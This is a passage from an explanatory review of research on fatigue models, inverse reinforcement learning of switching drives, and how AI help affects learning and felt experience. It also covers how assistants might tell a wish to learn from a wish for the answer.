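Here R is the reward and E the effort, both coded as levels. The three rewards count as 4, 5 and 6, and the three grips as 2, 3 and 4. The number k is how much the person dislikes effort when fresh. RF is recoverable fatigue and UF is unrecoverable fatigue, and each starts at 0.5. Work raises both, while rest lowers only RF:

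$$\text{after work: } RF \leftarrow RF + \alpha E, \quad UF \leftarrow UF + \theta E \qquad\quad \text{after rest: } RF \leftarrow RF - \delta\,T_{\text{rest}}$$

T_rest is the time spent resting, and RF never drops below its starting value. The parameters α, δ and θ differ between people. Rest has a value of 1, and the softmax formula turns the values of rest and work into a probability of working.

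The table shows five trials for one person, each offering 6 credits for the hardest grip (E = 4, R = 4). The parameters are invented: k = 0.1, β = 2, α = 0.1, θ = 0.05, and δ = 0.1 per second, with five-second rests.

| Trial | RF | UF | Value of working | Chance of working | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 − 1.0 × 1.6 = 2.40 | 94% | Works |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 4 − 1.6 × 1.6 = 1.44 | 71% | Works |
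| 3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4 − 2.2 × 1.6 = 0.48 | 26% | Rests |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4 − 1.7 × 1.6 = 1.28 | 64% | Rests |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4 − 1.4 × 1.6 = 1.76 | 82% | Works |

By trial 5, two rests have removed all her recoverable fatigue, but she is still less willing to work than at the start. These parameters exaggerate the speed of the process so that it shows within five trials. "Unrecoverable" means only that rests of a few seconds don't help. The experiment doesn't show whether a night's sleep would help.

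To find out what people would accept when fresh, Müller and colleagues first gave them 75 choices and made them carry out only a random tenth. In that round, people accepted each offer later used in the main task at least 95 percent of the time. In the main task, they accepted the same offers less often as their effort added up, and the decline was steeper for harder grips, as the formula predicts. Effort and reward still strongly affected choices in the last 27 trials, so people hadn't simply become bored and started choosing at random. A model with both kinds of fatigue did better than models with one kind or none, even after the AIC's penalty for extra parameters. Müller and colleagues can't fully rule out that the slow component reflects boredom or time on the task.

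An assistant could borrow the two-round design by learning which exercises the student takes on in the morning, when she is fresh, and treating a drop in the evening as a sign of fatigue. The estimates would be rough, because she makes far fewer than 216 comparable choices in an evening and nobody has graded her exercises by effort.

Those participants controlled their own fatigue by resting when they liked, whereas Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2020) imposed it in *Neural mechanisms underlying the effects of physical fatigue on effort-based choice*. Twenty people first made a round of choices while rested. They then gripped a handle until they were failing three quarters of the attempts, and gripped it again between further rounds of choices. Each choice was between a certain, moderate effort and a coin toss between a large effort and none, with no reward for either. Hogan and colleagues modeled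 how strongly a person wants to avoid an effort x as x^ρ, and the average ρ rose from 1.39 to 1.88. At those values, doubling an effort multiplies the desire to avoid it by 2.6 for a rested person and by 3.7 for an exhausted one. ρ didn't change in a control group that made the choices twice without the gripping.

The randomness of people's choices did not change significantly. In this task, fatigue seems to have changed what people wanted but not how reliably they acted on it, though choosing between two buttons leaves less room for slips than reading a column of data late at night. In five of the twenty people, ρ fell, meaning that they were more willing to gamble for a chance of doing nothing when exhausted. Some of those five results may reflect noisy estimates, but an assistant that assumed the average pattern could misread a fair number of its users.

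### Being tired and wanting to stop

A model fitted to choices might describe a person's willingness to work without describing how tired she feels. Müller and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in 2021 in which 40 people squeezed or rested as instructed, rather than choosing, and rated how tired they were after each trial. Ratings rose with effort, fell after a rest and did not depend on the reward. The model with both kinds of fatigue again fitted best.

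Müller, Milton and colleagues (2026), in *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions*, report three experiments of this kind with 121 people in total. One group rated how hard each squeeze had been and two groups rated their tiredness. The third experiment partly reuses data from the 2021 follow-up, so it is not an independent replication. For the ratings of difficulty, the model multiplies the force of the squeeze by the sum of a personal constant and current fatigue, so the same squeeze should feel harder later on, and it did. For a typical participant, the model accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in ratings. That figure somewhat overstates the model's success in the tiredness experiments, because the rating scale started each time at the person's previous answer, which makes the ratings change smoothly and so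 easier to fit.

Rest trials took as long as work trials but did not raise tiredness. Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of fatigue, and an assistant would do better to count the hard problems a student has attempted. The work trials involved squeezing rather than solving problems, but the 2026 paper cites work by Matthews and others in which the same model predicted choices about mental effort. This makes it more plausible that the model applies to a statistics exercise.

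So the same equations describe both felt tiredness and refusals to work, but no participant in these studies both chose freely and rated their tiredness on every trial. The 2021 choice experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, because its participants rated their tiredness once before and once after. Ratings rose by about one point out of ten. People whose choices implied a larger θ, the speed at which unrecoverable fatigue builds up, also tended to report a larger rise (correlation 0.36, 95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.62). This correlation is far too weak for an assistant to infer one person's tiredness from her choices.

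The difference between what a person chooses and how she feels is clearest when the reward changes. The value formula adds reward separately from fatigue, so a high enough reward can offset any amount of fatigue in the decision. The next table uses the parameters from the five trials. "Tired" means the fatigue she had at trial 3, and a reward of 2 credits counts as level 2.

| | Chance of working, hardest grip | Chance of working, lightest grip |
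|---|---|---|
| Fresh, 6 credits | 94% | 99% |
| Tired, 6 credits | 26% | 99% |
| Tired, 10 credits | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Fresh, 2 credits | 23% | 77% |

A tired person working for 10 credits looks just like a fresh person working for 6. Similarly, a student with an exam in the morning may keep solving problems at a good pace while exhausted, and an assistant that judges tiredness by her output would give her another hard one. An assistant can also mistake indifference for tiredness, because someone who is fresh but sees little point in the exercise turns it down about as often as someone who is tired. Offering easier work helps tell them apart, since a tired person accepts nearly every light task while a person who doesn't care about the reward still refuses about a quarter of them.

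High rewards may even make people more tired. In the 2026 experiments, people who knew the reward beforehand rated squeezes for higher rewards as harder, or said they were more tired afterward. When they learned the reward only after squeezing, it did not affect their tiredness. Müller and colleagues attribute this to people squeezing harder than necessary when the reward is higher. Force measurements from the first experiment support this explanation, but in the second, people did not squeeze significantly harder for higher rewards, so something else may be involved. The results count against the idea that a reward relieves fatigue because it improves performance.

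None of these models includes a wish to stay fresh. In them, fatigue changes how averse people are to effort, but nobody avoids effort today to feel better tomorrow. The experimenters made such planning nearly impossible by presenting the offers in an unpredictable order. The student does want to be awake for her lecture, so she may stop before she is tired, unlike someone who only reacts to fatigue. An assistant could check whether she stops early only on evenings before a lecture, provided that those evenings don't differ from others in any other way.

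### Rewards that switch

Thirst and curiosity can change the reward itself, not just the effort of pursuing it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fits one reward function to the whole record. If a mouse runs to a water spout, drinks and then runs to the exit, that function has to make both places attractive at once, so it describes neither trip well.

Methods for switching rewards assume that the animal follows one of K reward functions at each moment and that the observer doesn't know which. They usually find the functions by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two kinds of guess:

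1. Start with K rough reward functions.
2. For each move, calculate the probability that each function was in force.
3. Refit each function by IRL, giving every move a weight equal to that probability, and refit the rule for switching.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose a mouse at a junction turns toward the exit, and its recent behavior gives a 60 percent chance that it is seeking water, 20 percent that it is going home and 20 percent that it is exploring. If mice in those three conditions make this turn 10, 80 and 30 percent of the time, multiplying each pair of probabilities gives 0.06, 0.16 and 0.06. Dividing by their sum gives a 57 percent chance that the mouse is going home and about 21 percent for each of the others. The turn then counts mainly toward the reward function for going home.

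Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, applied such a method to mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 positions. One end point of the maze supplied water. Ten of the mice had restricted access to water beforehand and ten did not. An earlier method had modeled the reward as a smoothly changing mixture of maps. Zhu and colleagues instead assumed that the animal switches between separate rewards, with probabilities that depend only on the current one. Their method predicted the moves of both groups better than the earlier one.

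For both groups, two rewards gave the best balance between fit and number of parameters. In the water-restricted mice, one reward led straight to the water and the other led back to the entrance, and the researchers called these "thirsty" and "tired". In the unrestricted mice, an "exploring" reward kept the animal wandering in the maze, and a "tired" reward again led to the entrance. The restricted mice mostly began thirsty and became tired later. The unrestricted mice tended to switch quickly from exploring to tired and then stay tired.

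A switching rule that depends only on the current reward gives a mouse that has just drunk the same chance of becoming thirsty as one that last drank an hour ago. The grip experiments suggest that such a rule is wrong for fatigue, which depends on how much work and rest came before. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the rule with a small recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. They first tested this method, called PRISM, on a simulated traveler whose chance of giving up grew by 15 percentage points with every barrier it hit. PRISM tracked the growing frustration, and its recovered rewards were slightly closer to the true ones than those of the 2023 method. Sheng and colleagues compare the two methods directly only in that simulation.

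The researchers compared PRISM with SWIRL, a 2025 method that uses a fixed number of past steps, on the water-restricted mice. They scored each method by the log-likelihood it assigned to moves it had not been trained on. A score closer to zero is better, and raising e to the score gives the typical probability that the method assigned to the mouse's actual move.

| Model | Test log-likelihood per move | Typical probability of the actual move |
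|---|---|---|
| Random choice among four moves | −1.39 | 25% |
| PRISM, one reward | −0.87 | 42% |
| PRISM, two rewards | −0.76 | 47% |
| SWIRL | −0.73 | 48% |
| PRISM, three rewards | −0.65 | 52% |
| PRISM, six rewards | −0.52 | 59% |

The improvement from one reward to three is large enough to suggest that the mice did pursue different things at different times. PRISM's lead over SWIRL calls for more caution. PRISM's network uses each position and the move the mouse made there to infer which reward was in force. If the test scores come from the same calculation, the network was already given the move it is being scored on. This would also help explain why the score keeps improving with every added reward. PRISM also currently works only on complete records, so an assistant could use it to review last week's evenings but not to follow tonight's.

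### Who names the drives

The algorithms output numbered reward functions, and the researchers name them. Sheng and colleagues settled on three for the water-restricted mice and called them "water", "home" and "explore". Their "home" function sends the mouse toward the entrance, as does the one that Zhu and colleagues call "tired", but nobody measured whether the mice were tired. Zhu and colleagues themselves say that the water-restricted mice turn back as they get enough water, which fits satisfied thirst at least as well as fatigue. The mice might also have felt safer near the entrance.

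The number of drives is partly a choice too. Zhu and colleagues used the two rewards that a statistical criterion favored. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the maze has two obvious destinations, exploration is a natural third, and SWIRL's main results also use three. They report that the gains level off from four drives onward, though adding the fourth still raises the score from −0.65 to −0.59.

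The same thing would happen with a student. A program might find that her clicks fall into two patterns, long attempts with many questions and short ones with requests for answers. The second pattern would fit tiredness, boredom or being in a hurry equally well. If the program labels it "tired" and the assistant suggests that she go to bed, the data don't support that suggestion. Justifying the label would take evidence from outside the clicks. One test would be whether the pattern appears more often after hard work, goes away after rest and disappears when the work gets easier, as the grip experiments predict for fatigue.

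With animals, researchers can look for such support in the brain. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) used recordings of mice roaming an arena with no reward, and measurements of their dopamine, a chemical messenger that carries reward-related signals. Earlier work had divided the mice's behavior into short units, such as grooming and sniffing, and had shown that a simulated animal rewarded with the recorded dopamine reproduced the order in which real mice performed them. Wu and colleagues instead inferred the reward for each transition between units from the behavior alone, then compared it with the dopamine.

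The correlation between average inferred reward and average dopamine was about 0.3, which means that the inferred rewards account for about 9 percent of the variation in dopamine. The researchers' method, which infers a distribution of rewards for each transition, did better than methods that infer a single number. The inferred distributions also resembled those of the dopamine signal, but the researchers had chosen a lopsided family of curves because they already knew that dopamine signals are lopsided. The correlation is encouraging evidence that inferred rewards relate to something inside the animal. It doesn't validate any label in the maze studies, because these were different mice and the method did not look for switching rewards.

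### Assistants that allow for fatigue

An assistant can use a fatigue model without inferring much at all, if it knows how much work the person has done. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, consider a program that sorts images, such as tissue samples, and passes some of them to a human expert. Programs of this kind usually assume that the expert is equally accurate all day. Here the expert's accuracy depends on ρ, the number of images she has already handled. It first climbs during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

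$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{\,k(\rho - \bar\rho L)}}$$

L is the length of the session, and ρ̄ is the fraction of it at which accuracy falls fastest. With one of the paper's parameter sets and a session of 100 images, the expert's accuracy starts at 90 percent, rises to almost 100 percent after five images, and falls to 73 percent after 60. The program learns by trial and error which images to pass to the expert, within a limit on how many the expert should see.

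Zhang and colleagues score each method by its accuracy averaged over all ways of dividing the work between program and expert. On a standard set of photographs, allowing for fatigue helped most when the expert tired quickly. Their method then scored 72.4, against 67.4 for the best of four other methods. When she barely tired, the scores were 79.6 and 78.8.

The expert in all these tests is a simulation that tires according to the same type of formula used in training. Zhang and colleagues also tried a decline measured in real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 mammograms, and their method still performed better than the alternatives. But they applied that curve to simulated decisions about other images. Their expert also never recovers during a session, and every image tires her equally. In Müller and colleagues' terms, all of her fatigue is unrecoverable,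 so a break would not help and the program can only limit how often it consults her. The program's reward counts only correct answers, not whether she minds being tired.

A study with real people shows why that omission matters. In *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming* (Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues, 2024), 26 people each worked with a robot to put out simulated fires while also repairing and refilling its water supply. A POMDP controller used the person's heart and eye measurements, keystrokes and clicks to decide whether the robot should drive itself or the person should steer it. The hidden state was whether the team was performing well. After each ten-minute mission, participants filled in a standard workload questionnaire, on which higher scores mean a heavier load.

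| How the controller chose the robot's mode | Median fires put out | Median reported workload |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 61.2 |
| Adaptively, with the POMDP | 24 | 65.3 |
| Always manual | 22.5 | 71.0 |
| Always automatic | 27 | 40.0 |

The adaptive controller put out more fires than the random one, but the median reported workload was slightly higher, and Angelotti and colleagues call the effect on workload inconclusive. Only the arrangement that never handed the steering to the person clearly felt easier. They left it out of their main comparison, partly because the operator has to stay alert and in control in a critical mission. One would expect this result from a controller rewarded for putting out fires. If a tired student's comfort is part of the goal, the assistant's reward has to include it, or the assistant may get more work out of her without making her evening any easier.

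### Sensors and the law

A heart-rate monitor could help detect fatigue in the motivated student who keeps working while exhausted, since she can't easily hide her pulse, but only if it is trained to detect fatigue. Angelotti and colleagues trained theirs on performance, labeling every moment of the lowest-scoring missions as poor and every moment of the highest-scoring ones as good. A sensor trained this way will miss fatigue that doesn't affect the score. To detect fatigue itself, it would need training data in which fatigue varies for a known reason, such as Hogan and colleagues' exhausting grips, or in which people report how tired they are.

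The signals are also unstable. The program in the firefighting study relied heavily on heart-rate variability, which is how much the time between heartbeats varies, and compared it with a one-minute resting baseline recorded before each mission. One person's baseline could differ by as much as a factor of eight between missions on the same day. The program distinguished good from poor performance with about 67 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Taking more readings during a mission may not help much, because they all depend on the same baseline.

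The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. An explanatory recital in the Act counts satisfaction and amusement as emotions but excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue". It gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes the way a person types but not the meaning of what she writes.

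A tutoring program run by the student's university could therefore legally infer from her typing rhythm that she is tired, but not that she is enjoying herself. The recital doesn't list boredom, but its list only gives examples, so a cautious designer would treat boredom as covered. It therefore matters legally whether the program infers that she is tired or that she wants to stop, and slow typing late in the evening is consistent with both. If the university wants to know whether she wants to stop, it is legally safer to have the program ask her.

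## Tell a wish to learn from a wish for the answer

A student who says "Solve this" about a statistics exercise may want a finished solution to study, or she may want only the final answer because the exercise counts toward her grade and statistics isn't her subject.

The difference between wanting to learn and wanting the answer often shows only later, when the person works alone. Even then, a student's exam result is evidence of what she learned and only indirectly of what she wanted. A student who badly wanted to understand may fail because the assistant gave her the wrong kind of help.

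*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests that enforces no limits on AI use. It starts from the premise that two programmers can submit the same AI-assisted work although only one has learned from it. The study links one pattern in the practice records to AI use. This pattern was associated with slower growth in skill for most users, but not for those on the rosters of two major international contests. Among recent entrants who reached one of these contests, a larger shift toward the pattern was associated with better results without AI. The practice records alone would not have distinguished these groups. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the general point that usage records show the use of existing skills far more readily than the formation of new ones.

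### Performance, felt learning and actual learning

Performance with help is how well a person does while the assistant is available. Felt learning is how much she thinks she has learned. Actual learning is the change in what she can do alone, which researchers estimate with an unaided test. Someone who wants the skill wants actual learning, but the other two are easier to observe. Curious people are attracted by learning progress, and an assistant can create a false impression of it because help raises their scores.

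Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured all three with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. *PNAS* published the study in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Some classes practiced with only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chat window for GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which gave the same model the correct solution, common mistakes, and instructions to offer hints without revealing the answer.

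Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. During the tasks, half had an AI assistant that could write all the code.

Two other studies compared teaching methods without AI. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared active instruction with lectures in introductory college physics. Every student took a class of each kind, according to Meristem's summary for teachers, *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning*. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) did the same with 146 medical students. In the active session,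 teams discussed each case before the instructor explained it. In the lecture, the instructor talked through similar material alone.

| | Performance with help | Felt learning | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base, compared with no AI | 48% higher | No lower | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor, compared with no AI | 127% higher | Students thought they did better in the exam | No significant difference |
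| AI for a new Python library, compared with no AI | Similar speed; 26 of 26 finished, against 22 of 26 | Lower | 4.15 points lower, out of 27 |
| Active physics class, compared with lecture | No AI or other aid studied | Lower | Higher |
| Active medical class, compared with lecture | No AI or other aid studied | 0.56 standard deviations higher | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

The percentages for the high school are relative to low baseline scores. Students without AI averaged 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 in the exam. GPT Base raised practice scores by about 14 points and lowered exam scores by about 5. The students who used it did not think they had learned less.

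Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse on the exam mainly because they had used GPT Base as a crutch. The program gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time, but its logical errors on a practice problem did not significantly worsen students' results on the matching exam problem. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" This is weak evidence about what the students wanted, because practice counted toward their final grades, and even a student who hoped to learn the material had a reason to ask.

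The programmers' quiz gap is 15 percent of the total, although Shen and Tamkin call it 17 percent, and a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50 and 67 percent. The programmers with AI scored lower and also reported learning less. The physics students felt they learned less from active learning when they had actually learned more. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method* relays the explanation that students at first take the extra effort of active learning as a sign that they are learning poorly. The medical students learned more and felt that they had, although their "feeling of learning" score also included their enjoyment of the session and their rating of the instructor.

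People's sense of how much they learned can therefore be accurate, miss a difference, or be the opposite of what happened, so an assistant can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount of overconfidence. AI help doesn't always reduce learning. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who practiced with a code generator did slightly better a week later than those who practiced without one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also had to modify code by hand after the tasks with AI, which may have protected their learning.

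### What people do after they get the answer

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers and sorted those with AI into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
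| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people who scored 39 percent and those who scored 86 percent started in nearly the same way, by having the assistant write the code. They differed in the next few messages, when the high scorers asked how the code worked. An assistant that refused to write code would have obstructed both groups, and one that classified people by their opening request would have failed to tell them apart.

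These groups are tiny, and nobody assigned people to a pattern, so the high scorers may have been better programmers to begin with. The patterns are also little help in telling who wanted to learn, because everyone received a flat $150 and an instruction to finish as fast as possible. A participant who pasted in the code may have been curious about Trio but followed the instruction.

The pilot studies showed that unaided tests are hard to enforce. In the first pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25 percent did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin eventually relied on screen recordings. A student testing herself at home has nobody watching, so her result is informative only if she wants to know what she can do without AI.

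### Making the answer a deliberate choice

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would take fewer complete answers if they saw what this meant for their practice. In August 2026, 704 adults in the United Kingdom worked through ten fraction problems, then took a six-problem test without AI. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave the complete answer whenever someone explicitly asked.

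The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One had no AI and another had only the assistant. A third also received metacognitive feedback to help them judge their own learning. After each problem, a short text described how the person had used the assistant and what this meant for her practice, and suggested something to notice about her understanding. It didn't tell her how much help to request. A fourth group earned points for doing more of the work: 10 for a correct answer with no help or only guidance, 5 after asking for an intermediate result and 1 after asking for the complete answer. The last group received both the feedback and the points.

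| | People | Problems on which they took the complete answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Feedback multiplied the odds of taking a complete answer by 0.47 (95 percent interval 0.22 to 1.00) and the odds of solving a test problem by 1.51 (0.98 to 2.33). Maier and colleagues preregistered the direction of both effects and used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. Two-sided tests would double those values and narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong. People with feedback scored about 66 percent on average, compared with 60 percent for people with AI but no feedback and 65 percent for people without AI, so feedback only brought AI users back to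 about the level of people without AI.

Feedback barely changed the share of people who took at least one complete answer, which was about 38 percent with feedback and 39 percent with AI only. It does seem to have made taking answers less habit-forming. After taking one answer, people with feedback took the next one 56 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for people without it. Feedback did not make people's predictions of their own test scores noticeably more accurate. The points made people less likely to ask for any kind of help, but had no significant effect on their use of complete answers or their test scores.

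People who took more answers did worse on the test. Each additional 10 percentage points of answer-taking went with 32 percent lower odds of solving a test problem. People who were less sure of their fractions also took more answers, so prior skill with fractions may explain some of this link.

Based on these results, Maier and colleagues propose that taking the complete answer should be a deliberate choice. If someone pastes in a homework problem, the assistant would explain the relevant idea, then ask whether the person wants to apply it or see the solution. They suspect that their assistant's similar design explains why access to AI alone did no significant harm. In an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, 61 percent of participants said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. But every AI group in Maier and colleagues' experiment had the same assistant, so the experiment didn't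 compare it with one that answers immediately. The estimated effect of AI alone is also too imprecise to rule out substantial harm.

For a person who only wants the answer, the proposal adds an extra message and an explanation she doesn't need. If she typed "solve this", she made an explicit request, and the assistant in the experiment would have answered it. Maier and colleagues would also have the assistant complete an email or a tax return directly. The proposal therefore mainly inconveniences people whose task looks like homework but isn't, such as a parent checking a child's worksheet. The inconvenience is small, but it recurs with every problem unless the assistant remembers that the person prefers answers.

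Their suggested reminders could be more annoying. In one, the assistant says it has solved five integrals of the same type for the user this week and offers practice for the exam. A student might be grateful, but an engineer who needs the integral for a bridge would find it patronizing. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because the researchers didn't ask participants whether they wanted to get better at fractions.

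### Signs of learning in everyday conversations

Outside experiments, an assistant has only the conversation as evidence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, looked for signs of learning in 128,569 public conversations about coding or writing. They used a language model to label the users' 491,685 messages with a codebook they had checked against human judgments. In this codebook, a message is passive if it only acknowledges the reply, active if it uses the reply or asks for the next step, and constructive if the user adds reasoning of her own, such as by testing an implication, revising an assumption or stating a constraint.

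About 31.9 percent of messages fell into one of these three categories, and 4.9 percent were constructive. The constructive share was 5 to 15 percent in the coding collections and 2 to 5 percent in the writing ones. About a third of opening messages (32 percent) presented the conversation as a chance to learn. Constructive messages were more common in those conversations, but they also appeared in ones that began as plain tasks. The study left out conversations with fewer than four messages, so it missed people who ask one question and leave with the answer. Signs of learning are therefore probably rarer in everyday use as a whole.

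Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations contain no record of users' prior knowledge, motivation, outside goals or later learning. The labels can therefore mislead in both directions. A programmer who adds that her function must handle empty files has stated a constraint, but she may care only about getting code that works. A student who reads the solution and then reworks it on paper sends no message to label. The gap between coding and writing may have a similar cause, since a crash gives a programmer something to report, while a writer can revise a paragraph without explaining why.

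When the assistant's reply contained an explanation, the odds that the user's next message was constructive were also 1.7 to 2.9 times as high, depending on what kind of message the user had sent before. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so users who were already keen to learn may have received more of them. Still, a short explanation after the answer gives a curious user something to respond to, and other users can skip it.

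### Guess, wait for a study mode, offer both or ask

A correct guess from context requires no effort from the user, and context is sometimes nearly decisive. Few people who ask for help with a tax return want to master tax law. *LOOM* (Cui, Pu and Grossman, 2025) describes a system that takes guessing further by reading a user's everyday chats and proposing short courses. Ten colleagues and acquaintances of the researchers tried it for two days and mostly found the courses relevant, but wanted more control. The system describes each chat as something to learn, so a request for help with grouping customer records becomes "How to cluster customers", even if the user only wanted her customers grouped. She can ignore the course, so the mistake does little harm. It would do more harm if the same guess led the assistant to withhold the grouping, which is a good reason to let guesses determine what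 an assistant adds to an answer but not what it withholds.

A study mode lets the user say that she wants to learn, so the assistant doesn't have to guess. Maier and colleagues list ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode, which all emphasize guiding questions over finished solutions. A user who turns one on has agreed to the extra work, and GPT Tutor's results suggest that hints can prevent most of the harm to learning. But the user has to remember to turn it on, and she may want to understand the pairing without wanting to learn how to format the results table. The students who did worse with GPT Base had not noticed any problem, so they would have had little reason to turn on a study mode. An assistant also shouldn't assume that a user who leaves the mode off doesn't want to learn.

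An assistant can avoid having to classify the user by offering both the answer and help with learning. *Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue* (Cao, Shigyo and colleagues, 2026) presents CausaDisco, a system that answers a question first and then suggests four follow-up questions. In a test with 36 people, users found it more engaging than a comparison system and explored topics more widely. This design suits learners who prefer direct answers. The researchers had identified this group in an earlier study of 26 people and found that its members often struggled. The drawback is that once a student has seen a solution, she can no longer work it out for herself. If she might want to try again first, the assistant should put the solution behind a button, next to a hint. Her choice is then some evidence of what she wants, and what she does after opening the solution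 is further evidence.

Asking is the most direct option. "Do you want a hint or the solution?" takes one line, and she doesn't have to justify her reply. It is a better question than "Do you want to learn this?", which she may feel she ought to answer with yes. From her reply, the assistant knows what to show her now, but not whether she will learn anything from it. Whether asking is worth the interruption depends on how uncertain the assistant is and how bad a wrong guess would be.

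Wanting only the answer is legitimate. Most people rely on others for skills they never intend to learn, and a student who will never run another experiment may have better uses for her evening. Bastani and colleagues' results show that getting answers can reduce learning, but not whether the learning would have been worth the effort to a particular person. A school can reasonably require unaided work and provide a tutor that gives only hints, because teaching is its job. A general assistant has no such authority over an adult. If she asks it to solve the problem, it should, and it can add a similar unsolved problem in case she wants to try one herself.

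## Measure felt experience by asking

An unaided test can show what the student has learned, but not whether she enjoyed the hour, felt calm or was bored. An assistant can also estimate her tiredness from the work she has done and study her curiosity through what she explores. Pleasure, calm and boredom affect her behavior too, but her choices can't show whether she enjoys the evening as a whole.

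A person's face, voice and pulse provide some evidence of how they feel. But to interpret these signals, someone first has to learn which ones accompany pleasure, usually by recording people and asking them how they feel. Measuring felt experience therefore depends on self-report even when a machine takes the readings.

### Experienced utility and decision utility

Economists have traditionally objected that nobody can measure feelings, and that choices provide all the necessary information anyway. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) answer both objections in *Back to Bentham?*. Against the first, they argue that loudness and warmth are also private experiences, yet people's ratings of them rise with the physical stimulus in a similar way from one person to the next. Ratings of the pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks are just as regular.

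They answer the other objection by distinguishing two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which revealed preference measures. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he uses both toasters equally often. An observer who saw only his choices would conclude that the shocks don't matter to him.

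The pleasure or displeasure of a single moment is its instant utility, u(t), which is positive for pleasant moments, negative for unpleasant ones and zero for neutral ones. The total utility of an episode lasting from 0 to T is

$$U = \int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt$$

where v is a function that never decreases and has v(0) = 0. Kahneman and colleagues derive this formula from three conditions. Adding a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged. Improving any moment never lowers the total. Replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever the other parts are like. If equal steps on the scale also represent equal changes in feeling, v drops out and the total is simply the area under the curve.

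Under the formula, discomfort that lasts twice as long at the same level is twice as bad. The formula ignores the order of moments and doesn't discount later ones as the POMDP reward does. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the moments can be added up even though a hard walk feels worse after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, because the rating of the walk already includes the effect of the tennis. They apply the formula only where someone has separately judged that experience is what counts. That covers the student's wish to enjoy the hour, but not her wish to understand the paired test.

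### In the moment, the next day or overall

Experience sampling estimates the integral by asking people at intervals how they feel right now. If the student answers +2, −1, −3 and +1 at four random moments in an hour, her average is −0.25 and her estimated total is −0.25 × 60 = −15 rating-minutes. The moments should be random, because an assistant that asked only after she had solved a problem would overestimate how good she felt over the hour.

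The day reconstruction method asks people to divide the previous day into episodes and recall how long each lasted and how it felt. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) consider it as a way to value environmental projects by how people experience them. The method avoids interrupting people and records duration, but it relies on memory. A single later judgment, such as "How was your evening?", takes the least effort but relies on memory most, because the person has to recall her feelings and combine them into one answer.

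According to the peak-end rule, people later judge an experience by the average of its most intense moment and its last one, rather than by adding up all its moments. Suppose the student's discomfort, on a scale from 0 to 10, stays constant within each ten-minute block.

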